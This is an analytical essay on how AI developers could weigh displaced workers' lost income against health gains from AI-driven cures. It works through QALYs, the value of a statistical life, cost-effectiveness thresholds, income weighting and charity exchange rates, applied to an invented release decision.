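# How AI developers should weigh economic losses against health gains

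## The choice and the measures it needs

Governments and health services have long had to compare money with health. A safety rule for trucks raises the price of freight and prevents some deaths. A hospital that buys an expensive drug has less to spend on nurses. Health economists and moral philosophers have developed several methods for making these comparisons, which often give different answers. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of the problem, because their systems may speed up the discovery of treatments and may also take over jobs that people depend on for income. Some of these companies say they exist to benefit humanity. To act on that aim, they need a view on how much lost income a year of healthy life is worth, or a reason to think they shouldn't settle the question by calculation.

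### How company leaders have put it

In a 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described a future in which medicine has cured cancer, the economy grows at 10% a year, the government balances its budget and "20% of people don't have jobs." He also forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years.

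Amodei returned to the theme at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* reports that he thought growth of 5 to 10% could coincide with 10% unemployment, a combination with almost no precedent, since growth has usually created jobs. Chiang's *Read With Me* gives a rough transcript of the interview, in which Amodei uses software as his example. Some lead engineers at Anthropic had told him that they no longer wrote code themselves. Output goes up, but careers that people spent decades building may disappear. He expected there to be money to help those who lose out, and thought the difficulty would be getting it to the right people. In his worst case, about 10 million people, most of them in Silicon Valley, enjoy growth of up to 50% while the rest of the country falls behind.

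Others in the industry and in government doubt the job forecast. Within weeks, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded that AI could replace parts of a job far more easily than a whole one, and he expected growth of 4 or 5% without mass unemployment (Struyk, *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears*). In *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout would be*, Shontell (2026) collected opinions from more than a dozen senior executives, ranging from the replacement of every job to a net gain in jobs over ten years.

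The health gains are also a forecast. Amodei expects cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, but doctors quoted in *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) call that timeline impossible. According to *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (Semafor, 2026), he conceded in August 2026 that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised, and said the best reply to critics would be to cure cancer and other diseases. A developer weighing jobs against cures is therefore comparing two predictions, and may be more confident in one than the other.

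### What the companies have promised

OpenAI says its mission is "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Its Charter, a statement of principles, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system that meets this definition could do most of the work people are now paid for, so large effects on employment are a foreseeable result of success. The Charter also commits the company to use its influence for the benefit of all and to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power." It does not address uses that help some people a great deal and cost others their income.

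Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's "long-term benefit." Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance this purpose with stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Those people could include both patients who receive a new drug and workers who lose their jobs.

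Neither mission statement contains an exchange rate between income and health. Corporate purposes rarely include numbers, but the omission gives directors wide discretion. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, cites experts who say the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit conflicts with profit. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (Singh, *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*, 2026), so the company now faces that pressure for profit. The choice between cures and jobs is harder than that conflict in one respect, because even directors who cared nothing for profit would have to weigh one group's benefit against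 another group's loss.

### Measuring health

To compare a cure with anything else, an analyst needs a unit of health that covers both longer life and better life. The most common one is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY: one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts the same. Each state of health gets a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Researchers usually obtain the weights by asking people to make trades. If someone is indifferent between ten years with severe arthritis and eight years in full health, then a year with severe arthritis has a weight of 0.8 for that person. The number of QALYs in a stretch of life is the time in each state multiplied by the weight of that state:

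QALYs = (years in state 1 × weight 1) + (years in state 2 × weight 2) + …

Suppose a patient with heart failure would live four more years at a weight of 0.5 without treatment, and ten more years at a weight of 0.8 with it. Treatment raises the total from 2 QALYs to 8, a gain of 6. That gain combines extra years of life with better health in years the patient would have lived anyway, and the total does not separate the two. It also ignores how the gain is distributed among people. Fifteen years in full health for one patient and one year each for fifteen patients both come to 15 QALYs, which many philosophers find objectionable.

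Global health researchers more often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A DALY is a loss, so a good program averts DALYs where it would gain QALYs, and the weights run the other way, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The total has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with an illness × its disability weight)

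Suppose a woman lives with an illness of weight 0.2 for ten years and dies of it at 60, an age at which life expectancy in a standard table is 25 more years. Her illness accounts for 25 + (10 × 0.2) = 27 DALYs.

Analysts often treat one QALY gained as equal to one DALY averted. This is only approximate, partly because the two sets of weights come from different survey questions and partly because of how the table counts years lost. If a treatment postpones the woman's death from 60 to 75, she gains 15 years of life. But the table might list 13 remaining years for a 75-year-old, since people who reach 75 tend to live past the age that a 60-year-old can expect. Her years of life lost then fall from 25 to 13, a drop of 12 rather than 15. The gap is small enough to ignore when comparing methods on an invented case, and the QALY is the simpler unit.

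### Money at different dates and in different hands

A loss of income can stretch over many years, and a dollar that someone must wait for is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. Economists convert future sums into their present value, the amount today that would grow into the future sum at a given yearly rate:

present value = future sum ÷ (1 + rate)^years

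At a rate of 3%, $12,000 due in ten years has a present value of $8,929, because $8,929 invested now at that rate would grow to $12,000 by then.

Experts disagree about whether to discount health in the same way. The case for doing so is that discounting only costs can favor delaying a program forever. Imagine a program that will give people 100 healthy years whenever a government chooses to run it, at a cost of $1 million. If an analyst discounts the cost but not the health, waiting a year makes the program 3% cheaper and no less effective. The same is true every year after, so it always looks better to wait. Discounting both at the same rate removes this problem. Opponents reply that a year of good health in 2040 will be worth as much to the person who lives it as a year of good health is to someone now, and that people can't save health and earn interest on it as they can with money.

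Extra income is also worth more to poorer households. An additional $1,000 may pay for dental work in a household that lives on $20,000 a year, while a household on $200,000 may barely notice it. A convenient rule treats the value of an extra dollar as inversely proportional to income, so a dollar counts ten times as much for the first household as for the second. How quickly the value falls is an assumption, and some economists prefer a steeper decline. If the value is inversely proportional to the square of income, a dollar counts a hundred times as much for the first household.

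The same reasoning applies within a single household as its income falls. People first give up the things they value least, perhaps a holiday, and cut spending on rent and food only when the loss is large. A big loss therefore does more harm per dollar than a small one, even between households that start with the same income.

### The reference case

The methods are easiest to compare when they are all applied to the same decision. Suppose a developer has finished an AI system and can either release or withhold it. The numbers here are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic simple. They are also undiscounted, so a dollar or a healthy year counts in full whenever it arrives.

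| | Who | What each one gains or loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health gain | 2,000 patients who would otherwise die | 15 years in full health | 30,000 QALYs |
| Income loss, concentrated version | 100,000 workers on $60,000 a year | 20% of pay for ten years, or $120,000 | $12 billion |
| Income loss, spread version | 100 million households on $60,000 a year | $120, once | $12 billion |

In the concentrated version, the workers are displaced, meaning they lose established jobs because the work is automated or the employer eliminates the position. They find other work that pays $48,000 a year. In the spread version, people keep their jobs and each household loses $120 in a single year, for instance through slightly lower pay.

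The case makes several simplifications that favor one side or the other. It treats the gains and losses as certain, although both are forecasts. It assumes the survivors have full health; at a weight of 0.8 they would gain 24,000 QALYs. It counts lost pay but no other effects of losing a job. It also leaves out any income that the release creates for employers, customers or shareholders. In Amodei's scenario that income is enormous, since the economy grows fast while a large minority has no work. Leaving it out isolates the question of how income trades against health, but makes the release look worse for the economy than he expects it to be.

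Discounting would change the totals unevenly. At 3%, with each loss falling at the end of the year, a worker's ten annual losses of $12,000 have a present value of about $102,400, which lowers the concentrated total to $10.2 billion. The spread total stays at $12 billion because the households pay at once. The two losses, which were assumed to be equal, would then differ by almost $2 billion, and someone who cares more about the workers than the households could fairly object that discounting makes the workers' loss look smaller. The patients' 15 years would fall to about 11.9 each, or some 23,900 QALYs altogether.

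The diminishing value of income pulls the other way, though less strongly than one might guess. Everyone in the two versions starts on $60,000. Under the proportional rule, the last dollar lost by a worker who has fallen to $48,000 matters 1.25 times as much as a dollar lost by a household still on $60,000, and the worker's earlier losses matter less. The rule with the square of income raises the figure to about 1.56. Many people will feel that taking $120,000 from one worker is far worse than taking $120 from each of a thousand households. If they are right, most of the difference has to come from something other than these two rules, such as a still steeper decline in the value of income, some further harm in hardship itself, or a principle about how much anyone may impose on one person.

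### Who bears the loss and who gets the gain

Economic losses can fall heavily on some people, and health gains can be small and spread across many. People who discuss this kind of choice often assume instead that a great many people each lose a little and a few people's lives are saved.

The job forecasts suggest that losses will be concentrated. Amodei singled out entry-level office work, and in Davos he predicted more jobs in the physical world and fewer in knowledge work. One technology executive told Shontell that call-center and customer support staff were already becoming irrelevant. If these forecasts are right, some people will lose a large part of their income while others lose nothing.

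Health gains can also be spread. Suppose the release leads to a cheap screening test rather than a cure, and the test lowers the risk of death for each of 100 million people by 1 in 50,000. The expected number of deaths averted is again 2,000, but nobody can identify in advance who will be saved. Each person's expected gain is about two and a half hours of healthy life (15 years divided by 50,000). If the loss is spread too, the release is something like a purchase in which every household pays $120 and each person gets a very small cut in risk.

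The concentrated loss also looks different before anyone knows who will bear it. If 100 million households each face the same 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one of the 100,000 displaced workers, each has an expected loss of $120,000 ÷ 1,000 = $120, the same as its loss in the spread version. In principle the households could agree beforehand to insure one another, which would turn the concentrated loss into the spread one. The weak point is the assumption of equal chances, because a junior paralegal has reason to think she is more exposed than a plumber, and a plumber who knows this has little reason to join her insurance pool at the same premium. Patients' chances are unequal too, since those already ill on the day of release know that a cure would help them.

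### What a developer can vary

The reference case offers only a yes-or-no choice, but real developers can adjust at least the price, the pace, the uses they build for, and what they do with the profits.

**Price.** A developer could charge hospitals and laboratories less than it charges firms that buy AI to cut staff. Economists have studied how a firm that cares about social outcomes should set its prices. But the same general-purpose model can analyze proteins and answer customer complaints, and the seller may not know how a customer will use it. In the Axios interview, Amodei suggested a less targeted measure, a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3% of an AI company's revenue from the use of its models to the government for redistribution. According to Semafor, Anthropic has aimed for revenue of up to $200 billion a year by 2028. A 3% tax on that would raise $6 billion, half of the total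 loss in the reference case. Axios suggested that such a tax could eventually raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion in a year at 3% would require about $33 trillion in industry revenue, roughly the annual output of the United States.

**Pace.** A developer can also release its systems later or improve them more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits, and that building it too fast is reckless. He argued for slowing down so that work on preventing the risks can catch up. The risks he listed include serious economic disruption, loss of control over AI systems, and their misuse. He also wrote that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Delay causes losses of that kind whenever patients cannot wait. If a disease kills 2,000 people a year, a cure that comes a year late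 is too late for 2,000 people. The same delay gives workers another year of pay and time to prepare.

**Uses.** Developers choose which products to build and which customers to help. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei wants AI companies to steer business customers away from cost savings, which he describes as "doing the same thing with fewer people," and towards doing more with the same staff. He concedes that the market will eventually produce both. Customers also decide for themselves what happens to their staff. Bill McDermott, who heads the software company ServiceNow, told Shontell that AI agents had taken over work in his IT department and that he had moved the staff to other roles or put them in charge of the agents, but another employer with the same software could have dismissed them.

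**Profits.** Finally, a developer can give money away. Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News. The company also matches shares that its employees pledge to charity. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the business. OpenAI announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over a year in areas that include curing diseases and "jobs and economic impact." The foundation has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to two programs, one for life sciences and curing diseases and one for what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical work to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. Replacing all the lost pay of the 100,000 workers in the reference case would cost $12 billion, just under half of that commitment. The foundation describes neither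 program as a source of income for people who lose their jobs.

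## Adding up gains and losses in money

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a regulation or a public project is worth its cost. The analyst puts a dollar value on every gain and every loss, adds them up, and recommends the option with the largest surplus. In the reference case the losses are already in dollars, so the analyst only has to put a price on 2,000 lives. Defenders of the method think that price can be inferred from people's own choices.

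### The compensation test

Almost everyone can approve of a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, but such changes are rare, since even a useful new road runs through somebody's property. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker condition, now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. If a new port is worth $50 million to shippers and costs local fishermen $30 million, it passes, even if the shippers never pay the fishermen anything.

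The method has several strengths. Its prices come from the people affected, so the analyst doesn't have to decide for them what a quieter street or a safer car is worth. Someone who would rather keep $500 than have a slightly safer car has a fair complaint against a government that spends his $500 on the safer car. The total also includes effects on people whom public debate can easily overlook, such as customers who each pay a little more. Hicks argued that if a society adopts every change whose gains exceed its losses, it will make many changes with different winners each time, and nearly everyone will end up better off than if each loser had a veto. Defenders think governments should address inequality through taxes and benefits, and choose regulations and projects by their total net benefit.

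Applied literally to the reference case, the test awkwardly favors whichever state of affairs came first. To compensate the workers for the release, each patient would have to pay $6 million ($12 billion ÷ 2,000). If the patients could raise only $1 million each, they could offer the workers $2 billion, so the release would fail the test. If the developer had already released the system and was thinking of withdrawing it, the workers would have to pay the patients enough to make them accept death. Presumably no sum would do, so withdrawal would fail too. This happens because dying patients can offer no more than they own but can refuse any amount.

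Economists avoid this problem by valuing the health gain before anyone knows who will need it. At that point each person has only a small chance of being one of the 2,000, and people routinely accept small risks for money or pay to reduce them.

### The value of a statistical life

Most estimates come from wages. Jobs with a higher risk of a fatal accident tend to pay more than similar jobs without it. Suppose one job adds a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year and pays $1,420 more. Ten thousand people who take it can expect one extra death among them each year, and together they earn an extra $14.2 million. That sum is the value of a statistical life, the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided:

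value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,420 ÷ (1/10,000) = $14.2 million

Real jobs differ in many ways besides danger, so researchers collect data on thousands of workers and estimate an equation of roughly this form:

yearly pay = a + b × (yearly risk of death at work) + effects of education, experience, industry and so on

The coefficient b is the extra pay per unit of risk, holding the other factors constant, so it is the value of a statistical life.

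The example uses the current official figure of $14.2 million, which the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, kept up to date) sets for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department adopted its method in 2013 and adjusts the figure each year for inflation and growth in real incomes.

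The 2,000 lives in the reference case are worth $28.4 billion at $14.2 million each. The release costs $12 billion, or $6 million per life, so its benefit exceeds its cost by $16.4 billion.

The method is most convincing in the spread version, with the cheap screening test that lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 50,000. That reduction is worth $284 to the average person ($14.2 million ÷ 50,000) and costs each household $120. If every household contains one of the people screened, each gets something it values at more than twice the price, and nobody needs compensation. The calculated surplus is the same in the concentrated version, but 100,000 workers bear the entire loss, and a worker who would have paid $284 for the screening test loses $120,000.

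The wage estimates also have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and some take dangerous work because they have no better offer. People who choose such jobs may also mind danger less than others, in which case their pay understates what the average person would want for the same risk.

The $14.2 million figure also comes from working adults, who might have about 40 years left to live, while the patients in the reference case gain 15. If the value of a life depends on its remaining length, each year is worth $14.2 million ÷ 40 = $355,000, and a patient's 15 years are worth about $5.3 million. The total benefit falls to $10.7 billion, and the release fails by about $1.3 billion. Discounting at 3% reverses the result again. The 40 years become 23.1 discounted years, worth about $614,000 each, and the patients' 23,900 discounted QALYs are worth $14.7 billion, more than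 either version of the loss. The result therefore depends on whether future years are discounted, a choice most readers of the final figure would not notice.

US agencies generally assign the same value to the lives of adults of every age, but they have disagreed about children. In 2023, the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice the adult value. It dropped the doubling in a 2026 Federal Register notice, which cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi's objection that the approach had "no sound rationale." Wage data can't settle the matter, since children don't choose jobs.

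### Why a health service would refuse the same bargain

Health services use a different measure, the cost-effectiveness threshold, which is the most a system will pay for one extra QALY. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for about two decades. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE 2026), or about $33,000 to $46,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The United States has no official threshold, but the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a nonprofit that assesses drug prices, uses $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY.

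The release costs $400,000 per QALY ($12 billion ÷ 30,000), far above all of these figures. At $150,000 per QALY, the health gain would justify a loss of at most $4.5 billion. The release would narrowly fail even under NICE's special rules for ultra-rare diseases, which allow up to £300,000 (about $390,000) per QALY.

The two figures differ because the value of a statistical life reflects how much of their other spending people would give up for a little more safety, while a threshold reflects how much health a fixed budget could produce in some other way. Suppose a health service spends £3 million on a drug that yields 100 QALYs, and closes clinics that would have yielded 150 QALYs for the same money. Its patients lose 50 QALYs overall. Refusing drugs that cost more than £20,000 per QALY prevents that loss, however much an individual patient would have paid. The two figures would be closer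 if governments raised health budgets until people valued the health bought by another pound at only a pound, but governments stop well before that point.

The threshold is mostly the wrong measure for the release decision, because the $12 billion comes out of workers' pay or household income, and withholding the system would not give any of it to hospitals. The threshold would be right if the developer had $12 billion to spend on either this cure or other care. In that case, at £35,000 per QALY, other care would produce about 264,000 QALYs, almost nine times as many as the cure.

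Cost-effectiveness thresholds also depend on more than what a budget could achieve elsewhere. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that the increase, the first formal one since NICE began work in 1999, could lead the health service in England to spend 25% more on new medicines. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year as a result. The occamresearch blog post *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer* objects that the increase came from a trade negotiation over drug tariffs, not from a review of what the money would otherwise achieve. If other NHS services produce health more cheaply than the new limit, patients overall will lose more health than they gain from the increase.

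### Counting the jobs

Regulators already have to compare lost jobs with saved lives, since an air pollution rule may close a factory and prevent deaths in the towns downwind. Economists have often left lost jobs out of cost-benefit analyses, assuming that workers soon find others at similar pay. Masur and Posner (2012), in *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, criticized agencies for instead predicting how many jobs a rule would destroy and weakening or dropping the rule if the number seemed too high. The agencies did not disclose what number was too high or how they compared the lost jobs with the rule's net benefits. Masur and Posner proposed that agencies estimate the cost of unemployment in dollars and include it with the rule's other costs.

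The estimate of that cost is for a worker who earned $50,000 before losing the job. The worker's own loss is $100,000, or two years' pay, the same multiple as in the reference case. Costs to other people add as much as $160,000. If both parts rise in proportion to pay, the total for a worker on $60,000 is up to $312,000. At that upper figure, 100,000 lost jobs cost $31.2 billion, which is more than the $28.4 billion value of the lives, so the concentrated version fails. The spread version still passes because nobody in it loses a job. The concentrated version fails only if each lost job costs other people more than $164,000, and the costs to others are the least certain part of the estimate.

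The best evidence on what such rules do to workers' pay comes from the US Clean Air Act. After Congress amended the law in 1990, 133 counties were newly in breach of at least one air quality standard, and polluting plants there came under stricter rules. Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, used linked records of workers and firms to follow people between jobs and through periods without work. He compared changes in the earnings of workers in polluting industries in those counties with changes for workers in cleaner industries in the same counties and for workers in polluting industries elsewhere. These comparisons help separate the effect of the rules from local slumps and industry-wide declines.

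Workers in the newly regulated plants lost a total of more than $5.4 billion in earnings. Average earnings fell by more than 5% in the three years after the regulation began and only started to recover after about five years, according to *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016), a summary by IZA, the institute that gave the study a prize. The average worker's total loss equaled 20% of a year's pay.

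Losses varied widely around that average. In an earlier version of the study, Walker (2012) separated people who stayed with their employer from those who left within four years. Stayers lost almost nothing, while leavers lost more than 130% of a year's pay in present value, partly through time without work and partly through lower wages afterwards. The earlier version put the overall loss at $9 billion, so its figure for leavers may also be too high. But some leavers probably left by choice, and the job market of the late 1990s was unusually strong, so losses might be larger for workers forced out at another time. In the reference case, a displaced worker loses 200% of a year's pay before discounting, which is more than Walker found.

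Even so, the health benefits were much larger than the losses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had valued them at between $160 billion and $1.6 trillion in 1990 dollars for the first two decades, so even the lower estimate is about 30 times what the workers lost. The EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* (2011) covers a longer period and the full costs of compliance. It projected that the amendments would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020 alone. Its central estimate of the benefits was more than 30 times the costs, with a low estimate of about three times and a high estimate of 90 times. About 85% of the economic benefit came from fewer early deaths due to fine particles, and analysts price those deaths using the value of a statistical life.

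A developer could cite the Clean Air Act as a case in which society rightly accepted job losses for the sake of health. But in the reference case the benefit is only 2.4 times the loss, and a change in one assumption can reverse the result. The same change would not reverse it at the Clean Air Act's ratio of 30 to 1.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), the agency argued that past estimates gave "a false sense of precision" and said it would resume valuing these gains in dollars once its models met rigorous standards. A spokesperson said the agency still considers and values health effects. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, replied that the agency had published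 ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, with the approval of several scientific review panels. They added that costs are also uncertain. The agency's analysis introducing the new policy kept the cost figures and included six lines on their uncertainty.

Hubbell and Krupnick's point also applies to AI developers. If a developer put a monetary value on only the lost jobs or only the cures, and described the other in words, that choice would largely determine the result of the comparison.

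### Weighting dollars by income

So far every dollar has counted the same, whoever gains or loses it. Economists who object can apply a welfare weight, a factor that makes a dollar count for more when a poorer person gains or loses it:

welfare weight = (reference income ÷ income)^η

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If η is 0, all dollars count equally. An η of 1 gives the earlier proportional rule, and an η of 2 gives the rule with the square of income. The reference income is usually the national median. With a reference income of $60,000, the weights are as follows:

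| Household income | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| $60,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $180,000 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The UK Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, has used an η of 1.3, which it takes from research on how life satisfaction varies with income. In November 2023 the White House Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on how to analyze regulations, to let them weight costs and benefits with an η of 1.4. *Executive Order 14192*, which President Trump signed on January 31, 2025, ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, in which agencies describe who gains and loses but do not weight the dollars. The order also requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for every new one, and to keep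 the total cost of that year's new regulations, net of repeals, well below zero. These limits do not take benefits into account.

Supporters saw the weights as correcting a factual error. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, said that ignoring the declining value of extra income was "a clear empirical flaw" in much cost-benefit analysis. Equitable Growth (2023), a research group that studies inequality, gave an example of what unweighted analysis can leave out. When the first Trump administration proposed in 2019 to restrict who could receive food stamps, the official analysis recorded the billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer from the recipients to the government, so they didn't count as a cost.

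Critics replied that the weights turn an analysis of efficiency into a program of redistribution. With an η of 1.4 and household incomes of $20,000 and $180,000, protecting the poorer household's $10,000 car would count as $46,600, more than the $43,000 for protecting the richer household's $200,000 boat. Specialists were divided. Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the draft, supported a revision with some caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). Weights also require data on the incomes of everyone affected, and *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) discusses the modeling and data problems this creates.

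Everyone who loses income in the reference case starts with a weight of 1, and a worker's weight rises as the income falls. Adding up the weighted dollars on the way down from $60,000 to $48,000, with η equal to 1, gives

$60,000 × ln(60,000 ÷ 48,000) = $60,000 × 0.223 = $13,389

for each year, compared with the $12,000 that the worker actually loses. The 0.223 is the loss in log units of income, a proportional measure in which halving or doubling one person's income for a year is 0.69 units at any starting income. Over ten years and 100,000 workers the loss comes to 223,000 log units. In the spread version, each household loses 0.002 units and the total is 200,000. The concentrated loss is therefore about 11% worse.

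A deeper cut for a shorter time makes a bigger difference. Suppose the workers lose half their pay for four years. The dollars are the same, since 4 × $30,000 is $120,000, but the loss is 277,000 log units, 38% more than in the spread version. If η is 2, the spread loss is still about 200,000 units on the matching scale, the 20% cut comes to 250,000 and the 50% cut to 400,000. Multiplying these totals by $60,000 turns them back into dollars that can go into the cost-benefit sum:

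| Loss of $12 billion | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 each for 100 million households, once | $12.0 billion | $12.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| 20% of pay for ten years, 100,000 workers | $13.4 billion | $14.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 50% of pay for four years, 100,000 workers | $16.6 billion | $19.2 billion | $24.0 billion |

All nine totals are below $28.4 billion, so the release passes with every one of these weights if each life counts at the full official value. η would have to be about 2.4 for the 50% cut and about 7 for the 20% cut to reverse the result. Both are far above the values governments have used.

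Weights matter more once the analysis includes the money that the reference case leaves out. Suppose the workers' lost pay becomes profit for shareholders who earn $180,000 a year. In an unweighted analysis, this transfer of $12 billion is no economic loss, so the cure costs nothing. With an η of 1.4, the shareholders' gain counts as $2.6 billion and the workers' loss as $14 billion, leaving a net cost of $11.4 billion. This is the same problem as with food stamps, and such a transfer is probably closer to how AI would affect incomes than a loss that benefits nobody.

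### The judgments behind each total

Each version of the sum produces its verdict with the help of value judgments that the arithmetic does not supply.

| Method | Verdict on the release | Value judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted dollars, value of a statistical life | Passes by $16.4 billion | A dollar counts the same for everyone. Losses are acceptable without compensation if the total is positive. A life counts the same with 15 years left as with 40. |
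| Unweighted dollars, value per year of life | Fails by $1.3 billion, or passes with discounting | Saving a life matters in proportion to the years it has left. |
| Health-service threshold | Fails at any usual threshold | Other health care is the right thing to compare the cost with. A QALY usually counts the same whoever gets it. |
| Unemployment costs added, as in Masur and Posner | Spread version passes; concentrated version fails at the highest estimate | Harm to people around the worker counts as a cost of the release. |
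| Welfare weights with η up to 2 | Passes, by $4.4 billion in the worst case | Extra income does people with the same income equal good. The analyst may compare one person's benefit with another's. |

US agencies use the same official value for everyone's life. Studies generally find that poorer people, who have less to spend on safety, will pay less than richer people for the same cut in risk. If analysts followed each person's willingness to pay, they would value a poor patient's life at less than a rich one's. Using a single value amounts to a welfare weight on health gains. An agency that weights nothing else is therefore already departing from the rule that a dollar counts the same for everyone.

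Defenders of unweighted analysis also reply that weights belong in the tax system. Withholding the release would save the workers $12 billion but forgo health gains worth $28.4 billion. A government could instead allow the release, which would save the patients' lives, and raise $12 billion in tax to compensate the workers. Taxes discourage some work and investment, and in his earlier version Walker used an estimate that this costs the economy 40 cents for every dollar raised. The total cost would then be $16.8 billion, which still leaves society $11.6 billion better off than if the developer had withheld the system. On this view, weighting a release decision is a clumsy form of redistribution, because it helps the workers only by denying the patients a cure, and some of the patients may be poorer than the workers.

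The argument is sound if the government makes the transfer. But after the 1990 amendments, Congress set aside only $50 million for workers who lost their jobs because of the clean air rules, about 1% of the earnings that Walker found they had lost. The ordinary tax system would not fill the gap either, because taxes depend on current earnings, not past ones. A single worker whose pay drops from $60,000 to $48,000 saves about $1,400 a year in federal income tax and is still $10,600 worse off. Hicks's hope that gains and losses even out over many decisions is also less plausible for AI, because successive systems may keep taking work from the same occupations.

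A government that adds up a regulation's gains and losses without weighting them can still change the tax code later, but an AI developer cannot, so it has to predict what the government will do. If it expects the government to compensate workers fully, the unweighted total is a reasonable guide. If it expects something like the Clean Air Act program, the workers will bear the loss, and the developer can account for that by counting each dollar they lose as more than a dollar.

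## Exchange rates between income and health

Charities that work in poor countries face a choice much like the developer's, since they can spend the same money on cash for a family or on protecting children from malaria. A dollar value per life estimated from American wages is little help to them because the families they serve may live on a few hundred dollars a year. Some charities and academics therefore compare income and health directly. They decide what percentage increase in income is as good as a year of healthy life, and apply that exchange rate to every program.

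### Cash or medicine

GiveWell (2025), a nonprofit that researches and recommends charities, assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. On this scale, preventing the death of a five-year-old counts as 134, a forty-year-old 86, a newborn 84, and someone over 80 counts as 12. Averting one year of healthy life lost to disability counts as 2.3.

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* roughly estimates that a $10,000 donation could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. If doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit, correcting a case of clubfoot as 30, and preventing a death between the ages of one and four as 127, the three options are worth 15, 240 and 254 units. Cash would match the malaria medicine only for someone who valued extra consumption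 about 17 times as highly as GiveWell does.

GiveWell has changed its weights a good deal. At first it combined the personal values of its staff, which in early 2019 put a child's life at 48 and an adult's at 85. It then paid for a survey of people living in poverty and raised both figures to 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, and used their answers to set the current age curve. GiveWell says it is dissatisfied with the result, which it describes as a set of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments without a clear rationale.

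Since 2025 GiveWell has also set a lower bar for programs that raise incomes, to hedge against being wrong about the value of consumption. These programs qualify if someone who values consumption twice as highly as GiveWell does would rate them about as good as its health programs. *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* (2026) describes the research team that GiveWell set up in September 2025 to find such programs.

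Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, states its rate in log units of income. Until 2021 it valued averting one DALY at one log unit. It then doubled this to 2 log units, or $100,000 for people on $50,000 a year. One reason for the old figure was a feeling that a year of life could not be worth more than a country's output per person, because the total value at stake would then exceed all the resources in the economy. The funder's staff later decided that this was a mistake, because people can value their lives at more than everything they could sell.

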